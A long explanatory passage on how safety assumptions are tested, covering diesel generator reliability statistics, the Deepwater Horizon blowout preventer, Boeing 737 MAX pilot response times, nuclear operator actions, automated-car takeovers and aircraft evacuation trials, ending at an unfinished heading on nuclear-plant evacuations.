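Testing a single diesel every 184 days cannot prove 99% reliability within its working life, so analysts have to combine results from many engines and assume that these are alike. Plants can detect an unreliable engine sooner than they can confirm that an engine is reliable. A revised version of NRC's *Item B-56* described an interim programme that called for more frequent tests after an engine failed two or more of its last 20 demands. If the starts are independent, an engine with 90% reliability has a 61% chance of failing at least twice in any 20 demands. The chance is 34% at 94% reliability and about 2% at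 99%.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose staff start an engine ten times a day for six days, and each day's fuel and weather determine whether all ten starts succeed or all ten fail. If every start succeeds, staff record 60 successes but have only six independent trials, which support a reliability of 61%. Wear is a separate problem because it changes the engine's condition over a long series of tests.

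The trials must also resemble the real event. If an engine is freshly oiled before each of 59 test starts, the results support claims only about freshly oiled engines, however many times the test is repeated.

Shared faults also reduce the benefit of having two diesels. If each has a 6% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail about once in 280 demands. Bad fuel or a repeated maintenance error could make both fail much more often. So when one diesel fails, the NRC's model rules require staff to confirm, typically within 24 hours, that the other does not have the same fault, or to test it.

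### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil well, which the crew can close if oil and gas start to rise. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, made by Cameron, was on the seabed in the Gulf of Mexico. The drilling company Transocean was using it on BP's Macondo well. On 20 April 2010 it failed to seal the well, and the explosion and fire killed 11 people.

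The most detailed account of this failure is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The CSB had results from later tests of the preventer, which most earlier investigators lacked.

The stack contained several kinds of valve. An annular preventer squeezes a rubber ring around the drill pipe. A pipe ram closes around the pipe from two sides. The blind shear ram is the last resort, as it has to cut through the pipe and then seal the well. The CSB used pressure data, witness accounts and a computer simulation to work out the sequence:

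| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:51 p.m. | Oil and gas begin to enter the well |
| 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes the upper annular preventer, which does not seal |
| 9:47 p.m. | One or two pipe rams close and stop the flow |
| 9:49 p.m. | The first explosions occur |
| 9:52–9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, with no sign of a response |

Fifty-two minutes passed before the crew closed the first valve. Valves that closed a few seconds faster would have saved little of that time, but their speed could still affect whether they sealed. The CSB thinks the flow probably eroded the annular preventer's rubber as the preventer closed. A pipe ram with similar rubber did seal, and it closes faster, which leaves less time for erosion. Measuring closing times in still water would not reveal this difference in sealing. If the crew waits too long, the flow can also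 grow beyond what the valves can stop, so the time available to close them may run out well before an explosion.

The pipe rams stopped the flow from below, but the oil and gas already above them kept rising to the rig. The explosions came about two minutes after the rams had closed. For a valve on the seabed, the effect term includes the time the oil and gas above it take to clear.

### Two faults that cancelled out

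The preventer also had an automatic emergency system called the deadman. It was meant to close the blind shear ram if a fire or explosion cut the connections to the rig. Two control pods on the seabed, one blue and one yellow, checked for a loss of power, communication and hydraulic pressure. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to close the ram.

Several wires in the blue pod were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The CSB believes they falsely indicated a loss of power and communication from the rig. The pod then kept using its 27-volt battery to monitor the hydraulic pressure, and the battery ran flat before the accident. Transocean argued that the battery ran down afterwards, once the blue pod had worked as intended, but the CSB rejected this.

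The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. The valve that supplied high pressure to the blind shear ram had two electric coils, and either could open it. Someone had wired the coils so that they worked against each other when both had power, which kept the valve shut. But one of the pod's computers had a weak 9-volt battery, which had probably failed in the cold water, so only one coil received power. If the CSB is right, this is why the valve opened and the deadman worked that night.

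Tests on the recovered equipment could have hidden the problem. The yellow pod completed the deadman sequence in all three of the investigators' first tests, but the ram closed late in the first one. The CSB concludes that the weak battery gave out during that test and that the valve opened only then. A record of only passes and failures would have shown three passes and omitted the delay, which was the sign that something was wrong.

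The blind shear ram began to close, but the drill pipe was off-center in the preventer, and part of it was outside the blades. The ram squeezed that part instead of cutting it and could not close fully. It also punctured the pipe, and oil and gas began to flow again a few minutes after the pipe rams had stopped them.

The CSB's most likely explanation is that closing the pipe rams bent the pipe. Pressure inside the pipe rose far above the pressure outside it, which can make a pipe buckle. The CSB (2014) said that the drilling industry was still largely unaware of the reasons for this buckling. The pipe rams had worked, but closing them had apparently disabled the next protective action.

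Investigators found the wiring faults in the equipment, but the order of events is less certain. Earlier investigators had assumed that the pipe buckled days later, according to the trade magazine Drilling Contractor. Video evidence supports a separate activation of the ram on 22 April, during attempts to stop the flow with underwater robots. The CSB leaves open some other scenarios, including one in which the weight of the equipment above bent the pipe.

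### Why the routine tests missed the faults

The blind shear ram closed at low pressure when there was no pipe in the way and at high pressure when it had to cut one. A separate valve controlled each function. Industry guidance recommended testing the preventer's working components every week, but closing the ram at low pressure was enough to comply. The rules did not require crews to test the high-pressure function, whose valve had the wiring fault, so the ram could pass every week without anyone using the controls it would need in an emergency.

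The CSB acknowledges that repeated high-pressure tests might wear out the ram, the same difficulty as with the diesels. Its solution is similar too, which is to test the function on the seabed from each pod, but at a suitable interval.

The rules did not require a test of the deadman either. A study for the offshore regulator had warned in 2003 that such systems had almost no means of checking their own condition. If a battery or sensor failed, the crew might find out only when the system did not work in an emergency.

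After the accident, the regulator required tests of the deadman on the rig and again after installation on the well. The CSB found that these tests could still miss the same kinds of faults. Crews usually test the deadman by cutting off power and hydraulic pressure and watching whether the ram closes. Since any one of the four computers can close the ram, a pass proves only that at least one of them works.

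Suppose each of the four computers has a 95% chance of working and their failures are independent. All four would fail together about six times in a million demands. If three have already failed, the system would fail once in 20 demands, which is 8,000 times as often. A crew testing it once would still have about a 95% chance of seeing it pass.

Cameron's factory test checks each computer separately. In one part, the tester removes power and communication, waits 30 seconds to confirm that nothing happens, and then removes hydraulic pressure. The sequence must start within 15 seconds. The tester then repeats the process, removing hydraulic pressure first. According to the CSB, neither pod's wiring could have passed this test.

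The 15-second limit is for starting the sequence. The ram then needs more time to cut the pipe and seal the well, so a safety argument that used 15 seconds as the full response time would leave out the time needed for most of the physical work.

The yellow pod's miswired valve probably came from a rebuild on the rig, based on Transocean's internal emails, but the company could not find documents confirming the rebuild. Instructions it had published in 2002 included a check for this wiring mistake. The check would have exposed the fault because the valve would have stayed shut when both coils had power.

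### Component tests and end-to-end tests

A component test can pass because the tester has bypassed the faulty part. The CSB gives an example from its investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where a high-level alarm failed to sound. Technicians had tested the alarm every six months, typically by pushing its float up with a metal rod. This checked that the alarm would sound if the float rose, but a defect in the float probably kept it from working properly. The manufacturer's method was to raise the liquid level and see whether the alarm went off.

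An end-to-end test would include the float, but when a system has several backups, one working path can hide the failure of all the others. Testers therefore need to run each path on its own, from the first signal to the final action, and record the time as well as the result. They also need to test the whole system occasionally, because one protective action can interfere with another.

A crew can't safely create a blowout to find out whether the ram will cut a bent pipe under full pressure. The manufacturer can test the ram on shore, but the results apply only to the pipes and pressures in the test. The Deepwater Horizon's ram could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the crew had used in all the rig's drilling operations before 20 April. Even if the ram had closed on time in every test without a pipe in it, those tests would not have shown that it could cut this one.

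The full chain also includes the people who decide to close the valves. The CSB doubts that a blowout preventer can fail less than once in 100 activations once the crew's response is included, because so many other demands can affect how people perform.

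## How are the response times of human operators checked?

Many safety arguments assume that a trained person will notice a fault and correct it in time. Boeing assumed that the pilots of its 737 MAX airliner could do this in about four seconds. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the fault, but its tests left out alarms that sounded on both flights.

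### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigators, MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it.

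Pilots could stop or reverse the movement using switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the problem, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with a separate pair of switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement, counter it immediately and follow the standard procedure if it continued. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined how much protection the equipment, procedures and training had to provide, so an optimistic assumption about pilots could weaken the protection against their mistakes.

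The U.S. House Transportation Committee published its investigation of the aircraft's development in 2020. According to CBS News, the committee found internal Boeing data from 2012 showing that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS in a simulator, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in six internal reports over several years. AirInsight reports that four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about it, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee as saying that Boeing had no duty to share the result, and that federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds.

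One slow response doesn't show how often other pilots would be slow. The 2012 test also used an earlier version of MCAS, before Boeing extended it to lower speeds. But test pilots are unusually experienced, and a response of more than 10 seconds from one of them was a strong reason to test more people.

The flight recorders provide some real response times. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to reverse the movement about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. This was about three times the assumed response time, although he may have pulled on the control column earlier. He reversed only part of the movement, and MCAS acted again five seconds after he stopped.

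On the Indonesian flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully at the end. Each correction lasted only a few seconds, so the time to the first correction was not the full response time required. The hazard would have ended only when someone cut power to the stabilizer trim motor and left it off. A different crew had done this on the aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor fault, and landed safely. The response was therefore feasible, but crews could not be relied on to make it.

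### Why the simulator tests missed the problem

Boeing's tests simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not its cause. The pilots in the simulator saw a wheel beside them turn as the stabiliser moved, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose dropping, all of which indicated the same fault.

On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall (a loss of lift from the wing). Other alerts warned that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crews had to decide which of several procedures to follow first while the stabiliser was pushing the nose down. According to research cited by the NTSB, competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their responses. Boeing's tests could therefore measure how fast a pilot responded to a recognisable fault,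 but they left out much of the time needed to recognise it amid other alerts.

An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that a draft of the review found Boeing had complied with all certification requirements, but implied that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. Nobody had validated the assumption about pilots in the FAA's requirements.

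After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, describing the symptoms in more detail and telling pilots to leave the power off. After the second, it grounded the aircraft with an emergency order of prohibition, listed in FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021). By the time the aircraft returned to service, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and to move the stabiliser no further than pilots could counter with the control column alone. These changes made the fault less likely and gave pilots more time to deal with it, so safety depended less on a fast response.

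The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assumed that pilots would respond immediately, and the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. The FAA and the industry had already called for better methods in a joint study in 2002. Congress passed a law in December 2020 requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems of this kind, including failures that they expect to be catastrophic. If that law had been in force in 2012, Boeing would probably have had to report its test pilot's result.

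### Credited actions at nuclear plants

In the nuclear industry, a credited action is a task that the safety analysis relies on an operator to perform. NRC (2016), the U.S. regulator's guidance for reviewing such actions, requires the time available to exceed the time required, with a margin for uncertainty. Analysts estimate the time required by dividing the task into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump.

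A separate group then checks the estimate, for example by walking operators through the task. Finally, all of an existing plant's operating crews perform the task in real time on a simulator that matches their control room. For work outside the control room, they use the actual equipment or an accurate copy.

The NRC applies two acceptance criteria to the results. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimated time required, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose analysts estimate that a task takes 12 minutes. The time available is 20 minutes and the margin is 5 minutes. Five crews take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 16 minutes. Their average is 11.6 minutes, so they meet the first criterion. But the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 21 minutes, which exceeds the 20 minutes available, so the action fails the second criterion.

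If the margin between the two times is less than about 30 minutes, the NRC's staff look more closely, and the plant should use at least two methods for the preliminary check. One acceptable way to set the margin is to allow enough time to recover from whichever plausible single operator error takes longest to correct. If the crews can't complete the action in time, the plant has to change its approach and should consider automating the action.

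Even testing every crew leaves some uncertainty, because a crew that takes 12 minutes today may take 18 on another day. If the five results were independent trials and all were successful, the method described for diesel generators would give 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 55%. The margin therefore has to cover a lot of remaining uncertainty.

### What a demonstration leaves out

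For some actions during fires, the NRC's 2007 guidance accepts a demonstration by one established crew, chosen at random. Its appendix describes how to make the demonstration realistic. Workers should wear breathing apparatus if they are likely to need it in a fire, and should start from as far away as is reasonable. The plant should not choose its most recently trained crew and then let it prepare.

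Some conditions are still hard to reproduce. Smoke may slow people, water from sprinklers may cover the floor, a door may be locked, or a valve may be stiff. Staff may be unable to turn a valve during the demonstration because the reactor is running. People also differ in strength, memory and their response to stress. The plant must allow extra time for these factors or show that its estimate already covers them.

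The expert panel that met in 2004 tried to estimate the extra time. In one example, a fire threatens a cooling system and two workers have to pull electrical breakers and close a valve by hand. The example assumed that the whole response had taken 24 minutes in a demonstration. The six panel members estimated that it would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which had taken 4 minutes in the demonstration. One member allowed 5 minutes for this step and another 14.

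In a harder example, the fire had closed three other valves, which the workers had to reopen. The demonstration took 32 minutes, and the panel's additions raised the total to between 43 and 60 minutes. The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly to allow for correcting mistakes.

The NRC published this figure as an illustration, not a rule. It resembles the process industries' rule of thumb that a safety system should respond within half the time available. Both are useful starting points, but the panel based its figure on judgement and did not time anyone in a fire. A factor of two may also be too small if the demonstration left out the hardest part of the action.

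NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how tests at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, like those of the MAX, omitted the failure that would make the response difficult. After a pipe break, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and operators must switch them to another source before the tank runs low. In 1996, the plant introduced a procedure that assumed a reduced time of 11.3 minutes for this switch after a small break. The operators would have the least time if a valve between the tank and the pumps failed to close automatically. Salem's simulator couldn't model this failure, so the crews' tests did not include the extra steps it would require. The NRC found that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the reduced time.

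Plants can also increase the calculated margin by assuming that more time is available. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, a test in 1995 showed that an emergency water intake did not provide the required flow. The plant decided to rely on operators to shut off some less important equipment. To give them time, it assumed that a separate canal, not built to withstand an earthquake, would remain usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action, partly because the plant's safety report had never evaluated this use of the canal. A reviewer should therefore check the evidence for both the time available and the time operators need.

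The nuclear industry also has a standard for operators' response times, the American Nuclear Society's ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition gave minimum times that a plant's design had to allow before the safety analysis could count on an operator's action. In 1995 the NRC's safety advisers opposed using it to settle a long-running question about such actions, because they could not review the technical basis for its figures. By 2016 the NRC was warning that the figures had been checked on older, analogue controls and might not suit digital ones. The current edition dates from 2019, and the society reaffirmed it in October 2024.

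### The Hudson River simulations

In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese near LaGuardia Airport in New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. In its 2010 accident report, the NTSB examined whether he could have reached an airport instead.

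Pilots in an Airbus simulator tried to return to LaGuardia or to land at nearby Teterboro. In eight of the 15 usable runs, they turned towards an airport immediately and landed successfully. These pilots knew about the engine failure in advance and had been briefed on the manoeuvre, so they needed almost no time to detect the failure or decide what to do.

The investigators then made one run with a 35-second delay to allow for the crew recognising what had happened and deciding what to do. The pilot did not land successfully. The aircraft was losing height throughout, so the delay used up about a sixth of the time before it would reach the ground or the water. A single run can't show that a return was impossible after the delay. The eight successes in 15 runs are also limited evidence, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%, even if the runs were independent.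 But the physical effect of the delay is clear, and the immediate turns were not a fair test of what the real crew could have done.

### Taking over from an automated car

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads but need a person to take over when they reach their limits. UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, covers this handover. After the car signals the driver to take control, it must generally wait at least 10 seconds before starting an emergency manoeuvre to stop, though it may start sooner after a severe failure. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds.

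A car travels about 167 metres in 10 seconds at 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, and about 361 metres at 130 km/h, which later amendments allow. The car must continue to drive safely over this distance.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took a median of about 4.6 seconds, with a range of about 2 to 26 seconds. Those who had been reading took a median of about 6.1 seconds, with a range of about 3 to 21 seconds. Ten seconds would therefore have been too short for some drivers, although a designer who looked only at the medians might think it was ample.

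These drivers could take their time, so some of the longest delays may reflect caution. Drivers usually respond faster in urgent situations. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time From Automated Driving* and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer when they were using a hand-held device, and less time when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Studies with longer average times tended to have more variation between drivers.

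A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic, so a quick takeover isn't necessarily safe. Researchers need to measure what the driver does after taking the wheel, as well as when they take it. If nobody responds, the UN rule requires the car to stop itself. This is better than assuming that every driver will act within 10 seconds, although stopping in a traffic lane can also be dangerous.

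### Why surprise matters

People respond faster when they know what is coming. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green reviewed studies of drivers' braking times. Drivers who knew when and where a signal would appear moved their foot to the brake in about 0.7 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly entered their path. Braking is a simple action, so the difference may be much larger when a person also has to choose between several procedures.

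The slowest responses matter most for safety, and an average doesn't show them. Suppose 20 operators have 10 seconds to respond and take 5 seconds on average. If all of them take between 4 and 6 seconds, everyone succeeds. If 19 take 4 seconds and one takes 24, the average is still 5 seconds, but one person in 20 fails. Reports of response tests should therefore include the slowest times and any participants who never responded, because leaving out the people who failed would make the results look better than they were.

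Such slow responses are hard to study because a crew that has seen a fault once will be ready for it the next time. An engineer can start the same diesel engine 59 times to support a claim of 95% reliability, but a plant with five crews can get only five first responses to a given fault, and fewer if the crews talk to each other.

Testers can hide the date of a test, vary the fault and introduce it during routine work. Even so, pilots in a simulator and passengers in an evacuation trial expect something to go wrong, as would staff practising the shutdown of an AI system. The measured times are therefore usually closer to the best case than to the worst, and the safety margin has to allow for slower responses in a real emergency.

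## What do drills show about emergency and evacuation plans?

Many emergency plans rely on people who have never practised them, such as airline passengers or the residents of a valley below a dam. Planners use drills and exercises to test whether these people could escape in time. The airliner evacuation trial is among the strictest of these tests, yet even its times differ greatly from those of real evacuations.

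### The 90-second rule

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. The manufacturer must hold a full trial unless the FAA accepts that smaller tests and analysis would provide equivalent data.

*Appendix J to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the conditions of the trial. The trial takes place in darkness, with only the aircraft's emergency lighting. Participants can use one exit from each pair, and nobody on board knows in advance which ones will work. Bags, blankets and pillows lie in the aisles as minor obstacles. At least 40% of the passengers must be female, at least 35% must be over 50, and at least 15% must be both. Some passengers carry life-size dolls to represent infants. The manufacturer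 can't rehearse the trial with the participants. The clock stops when the last person is on the ground.

These conditions prevent some obvious ways of making the result look better. But all the passengers must be in normal health, the cabin contains no smoke, and everyone is waiting for a signal to leave. The trial therefore measures how long people take to get out, and excludes most of the time needed to detect an emergency and decide to evacuate.

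The FAA's first limit, in 1965, was 120 seconds. It cut this to 90 seconds in 1967 and credited better escape slides, according to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, a history of the trials. The limit therefore reflected what the equipment could do rather than how long people can survive in a burning cabin. The FAA explained in *AC 25.803-1* (1989) that the manufacturer's trial was meant to show a new aircraft's basic capability, while airlines held a separate trial to check their crews' training and procedures. The 90-second limit is a reasonable acceptance criterion for comparing aircraft, but a poor prediction of how long a real evacuation will take.

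### The Airbus A380 trial

On 26 March 2006, 853 passengers and 20 crew left an Airbus A380 in Hamburg in 78 seconds, using eight of its 16 exits. Rosenkrans (2007), in *'Over in a Flash'*, gives the rate as about 11 people per second. That is about 1.4 people per second for each exit used. Regulators accepted the result and approved the aircraft for up to 853 passengers.

The journalist Kieran Daly, who took part in the Airbus A380 evacuation trial, says in FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 evacuation trial full report* that half of the more than 1,000 volunteers were Airbus employees and half were members of local gyms. They took an agility test, which he thought would exclude only the very elderly or infirm, and did warm-up exercises before boarding. Even so, 32 people were hurt, including one who broke a leg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation*.

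The 78 seconds is a single measurement. By the method used for diesel generators, one success supports almost no claim about reliability, so confidence in the result has to come from the 12-second margin and from knowing how much such times vary. Daly later said he had little doubt that the 450 to 550 people an airline would typically carry on an A380 could leave within 90 seconds. That conclusion is sensible for similar people in similar conditions, but it doesn't extend to a cabin with many frail passengers or to a fire that blocks more than half the exits.

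### What happens in real evacuations

The U.S. transport department's inspector general reviewed 40 accident and incident reports in *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020). Only seven contained enough information to give an evacuation time. The times ranged from 57 seconds to about five minutes, and in all five accidents among them the evacuation took longer than 90 seconds:

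| Flight | People on board | Evacuation time (min:s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| US Airways 1549, 2009 | 155 | 3:00 |
| Dynamic International 405, 2015 | 101 | 1:48 |
| Delta 1086, 2015 | 132 | 5:00 |
| British Airways 2276, 2015 | 170 | 2:32 |
| American 383, 2016 | 170 | 2:11 |

The first is the landing on the Hudson River. The inspector general estimated most of the times from the sequence of events. For American 383, the Flight Safety Foundation cites the NTSB's figure of about 2 minutes 21 seconds.

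Poor communication between the cockpit and the cabin was a common problem. On two flights, an engine was still running when passengers started to leave. A certification trial can't reveal such delays, because the flight crew have no active role in helping people inside the cabin.

Passengers also stop for their bags. In 12 of the 40 reports, crew members described people leaving or trying to leave with baggage. After the American Airlines accident, the NTSB said it knew of no accident evacuation in which baggage delays had caused injuries, but it considered taking bags a recurring safety concern. These delays use up part of the margin, and how much that matters depends on the fire.

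The inspector general mainly criticized the FAA for not collecting the data needed to judge whether its standard was still suitable. The last accident that led the FAA to change the standard was a 1991 collision in Los Angeles. The FAA also gave the public some wrong information. In 2018 it told a passengers' group that manufacturers had held full trials of several aircraft, including the Boeing 737-300 and Airbus A320, with all seats at a pitch of 28 inches (the distance from a point on one seat to the same point on the seat in front). The inspector general found that both aircraft had more space between seats during the trials.

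### The cabin tests and the 2024 law

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to set minimum seat dimensions and review its evacuation standards. The FAA then used a cabin simulator to test how seat size affects evacuation, from late 2019 to early 2020. According to FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, 718 people in 12 groups each took part in up to four evacuations. The planned seat pitches ranged from 28 to 34 inches. The FAA concluded that current seats would not slow the evacuation of 99% of Americans.

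Senator Tammy Duckworth objected that the tests had included no carry-on baggage and nobody who was under 18, over 60 or disabled, according to the public radio station WRVO (2024). These omissions make it hard to justify a claim about 99% of the population. The 718 results are also weaker evidence than 718 independent trials would be, because people in a queue delay one another. The FAA asked the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, to review the work. Their panel found that the tests did not support the conclusion about seat size, according to an Aviation Week article that JDA Solutions (2025) reposted.

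Duckworth had meanwhile helped to pass a law requiring a broader study. Section 365 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024) directed the FAA to assess how children, older people, passengers with disabilities, baggage, seat size and animals affect evacuations, and to consider whether a significantly new aircraft design should always undergo a live trial. The deadline was 16 May 2025.

A year after that date, the study was still incomplete, according to *Duckworth and Baldwin Urge FAA to Review How Reduced Crew Size Impacts* (2026), from Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office. The delay holds up all the later steps. The FAA has 180 days after finishing the study to set up an advisory committee, 180 days after the committee's recommendations to report to Congress, and another 90 days to propose a rule. The committee has no deadline. Even if the FAA had finished the study on the day of the senators'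 letter and the committee had made its recommendations as soon as it met, a proposed rule could still have taken until August 2027.

### Japan Airlines flight 516

On 2 January 2024, an Airbus A350 landing at Haneda Airport in Tokyo struck a coast guard aircraft on the runway and caught fire. All 379 people on the airliner got out, but five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died.

The evacuation took between 11 and 18 minutes, according to accounts from the airline and Japan's accident investigators in CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact*. The longer figure is the time from the landing at 17:47 to 18:05, when the captain was the last to leave. The shorter figure probably uses a different start or end point.

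In those 18 minutes, the aircraft slid to a stop and the cabin crew looked for exits that were clear of the fire. The announcement system had failed, so they used megaphones and their voices. Only three of the eight exits were usable. The captain then checked the cabin for anyone left behind before leaving by a rear exit.

Most of this falls outside a 90-second trial, in which the aircraft is already stationary, everyone starts on a signal and half the exits work. A fair comparison would time the evacuation from the crew's order to leave and account for the smaller number of exits. The passengers therefore cannot be said to have taken 12 times as long as the rule allows.

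The total time still matters, because the fire was a danger throughout the 18-minute evacuation. It spread slowly enough for everyone to escape. In the 1991 collision in Los Angeles, passengers died from smoke inhalation while waiting to reach an exit. Whether an evacuation is fast enough therefore depends on how quickly the fire and smoke spread, and even a two-minute evacuation can be too slow.

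### Can models replace people?

More realistic trials could hurt more people. In October 1991, dozens of participants were injured in evacuation trials of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 in California, and one woman was permanently paralyzed. The FAA later changed the rules to make trials safer, including by letting manufacturers open the exits and inflate the slides before the start. Manufacturers must still account for the time this preparation would take, but they no longer have to test it together with the evacuation.

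Adding smoke, frail passengers and people struggling with suitcases to an evacuation trial would make injuries more likely. It is hard to justify exposing a frail volunteer to the risk of a serious fall to make a measurement more realistic. FAA officials told the inspector general that research on baggage could injure volunteers, and that a trial can't safely and reliably reproduce a real accident. They saw the trial as a repeatable standard test.

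Supporters of computer models and partial trials argue that these methods can provide the missing information without the injuries. Partial trials can measure single steps, such as opening a door. They can also make people hurry. After a fatal fire at Manchester Airport in 1985, Helen Muir and her colleagues at Cranfield, in England, paid a bonus to the first volunteers out of a cabin. People competing for the money could jam at narrow gaps, which orderly trials would be unlikely to show.

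A partial trial can miss a problem in the full plan. Airlines have to show that flight attendants can open half the exits and slides within 15 seconds. American Airlines completed demonstrations in 2025 with seven attendants on a Boeing 787 that has eight doors, according to CBS News. Since only half the doors have to open, a crew could pass without any attendant managing two doors at once. The senators are concerned about what happens when one attendant has to manage two doors up to 19 feet apart, with passengers pressing towards both.

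Analysis has become more common as full trials have become rarer. The inspector general counted two full trials and nine analyses between 2010 and 2017. In 2018 the FAA certified one aircraft model partly on the basis of a trial from 1974. Another manufacturer used data about 12 years old to show that people could leave through a particular door in time, although data about three years old were available. When the inspector general used the newer data, people could not leave through that door in time. In two other analyses, the manufacturer left out the exit times of flight attendants who had searched the cabin before leaving, which made the evacuations look faster.

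Computer models have a similar weakness. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* says that regulators would need experimental evidence for each factor in a model. A 2026 study simulated an Airbus A320 with fires in both engines, which left four exits usable. Across 27 combinations of seating and passengers' ages, the evacuation took 141 to 218.5 seconds, according to ScienceAlert's *The Most Efficient Way to Evacuate a Plane, According to Science*. The longest time was for a cabin in which 80% of the passengers were over 60.

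This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. The researchers gave older passengers a much lower walking speed, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Forscher warnen* explains, so a cabin with more of them was likely to empty more slowly. It would be more useful to know whether the model predicts the right total time, which could be checked by simulating an actual certification trial, with its passengers and exits, and comparing the result with the measured time. If the simulated evacuation took longer than the real one, the model's times for older passengers would probably be too long as well.

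Models can therefore fill part of the gap if people keep collecting new measurements. Older or disabled volunteers could practise moving from their seats to a door in a ground-level mock-up without going down a slide. Real evacuations are another source of measurements, and recording them causes no additional injuries. In one study, the NTSB counted 42 evacuations in the United States in 16 months, or about one every 11 days, but by 2020 the FAA still had no system for collecting evacuation times. It would be worth setting one up before attempting much more dangerous trials.

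### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. It belonged to the mining company Vale, whose canteen and offices stood downstream. The mud reached them within a minute or two, while many employees were having lunch.

Brazilian rules defined a self-rescue zone close to each dam, where the authorities could not reach people in time. It extended at least 10 kilometres downstream or as far as the mud would travel in 30 minutes, whichever was greater. The mine's owner had to warn everyone in the zone, who would then have to escape by themselves. Vale's plan relied on sirens and marked routes to meeting points. It also divided emergencies into levels of increasing severity, which works best if a dam shows signs of trouble before it fails.

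An expert panel appointed by Vale's lawyers and led by Peter Robertson reported in 2019 that the dam's slope collapsed in less than 10 seconds, with no apparent signs of distress beforehand. Detection therefore used up time after the collapse, when the people in the canteen had almost none to spare.

The sirens did not sound. Vale's chief executive first said the mud had engulfed the siren before it could go off. The company later said the collapse had been too fast for staff to activate the sirens by hand. The second explanation suggests that the plan was flawed even if all the equipment worked, because someone had to learn of the collapse, understand it and activate the alarm, and these steps alone could take longer than the mud took to reach the canteen. Two days later, sirens at the site sounded because of fears about another dam.

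An automatic siren would have helped some people further down the valley, but perhaps not those in the canteen. If it had sounded at the moment of collapse and the mud had arrived 60 seconds later, someone who left immediately could have covered 96 metres at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used for placing light curtains. After a 30-second delay, they could have covered only 48 metres. Those able to run would have got further, but a crowd would also have needed time to get through the canteen doors.

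Vale said residents took part in a drill in June 2018 and employees received training that October. Drills and training can teach people where to go when they hear an alarm. But the organisers decide when a drill begins, so it doesn't test whether anyone would detect a sudden collapse and sound the alarm in time. A drill also can't give people more time to escape, whereas moving them further away can. Brazil's mining regulator took this more direct approach in February 2019 by banning canteens and similar buildings from self-rescue zones.

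### Evacuation times around nuclear plants

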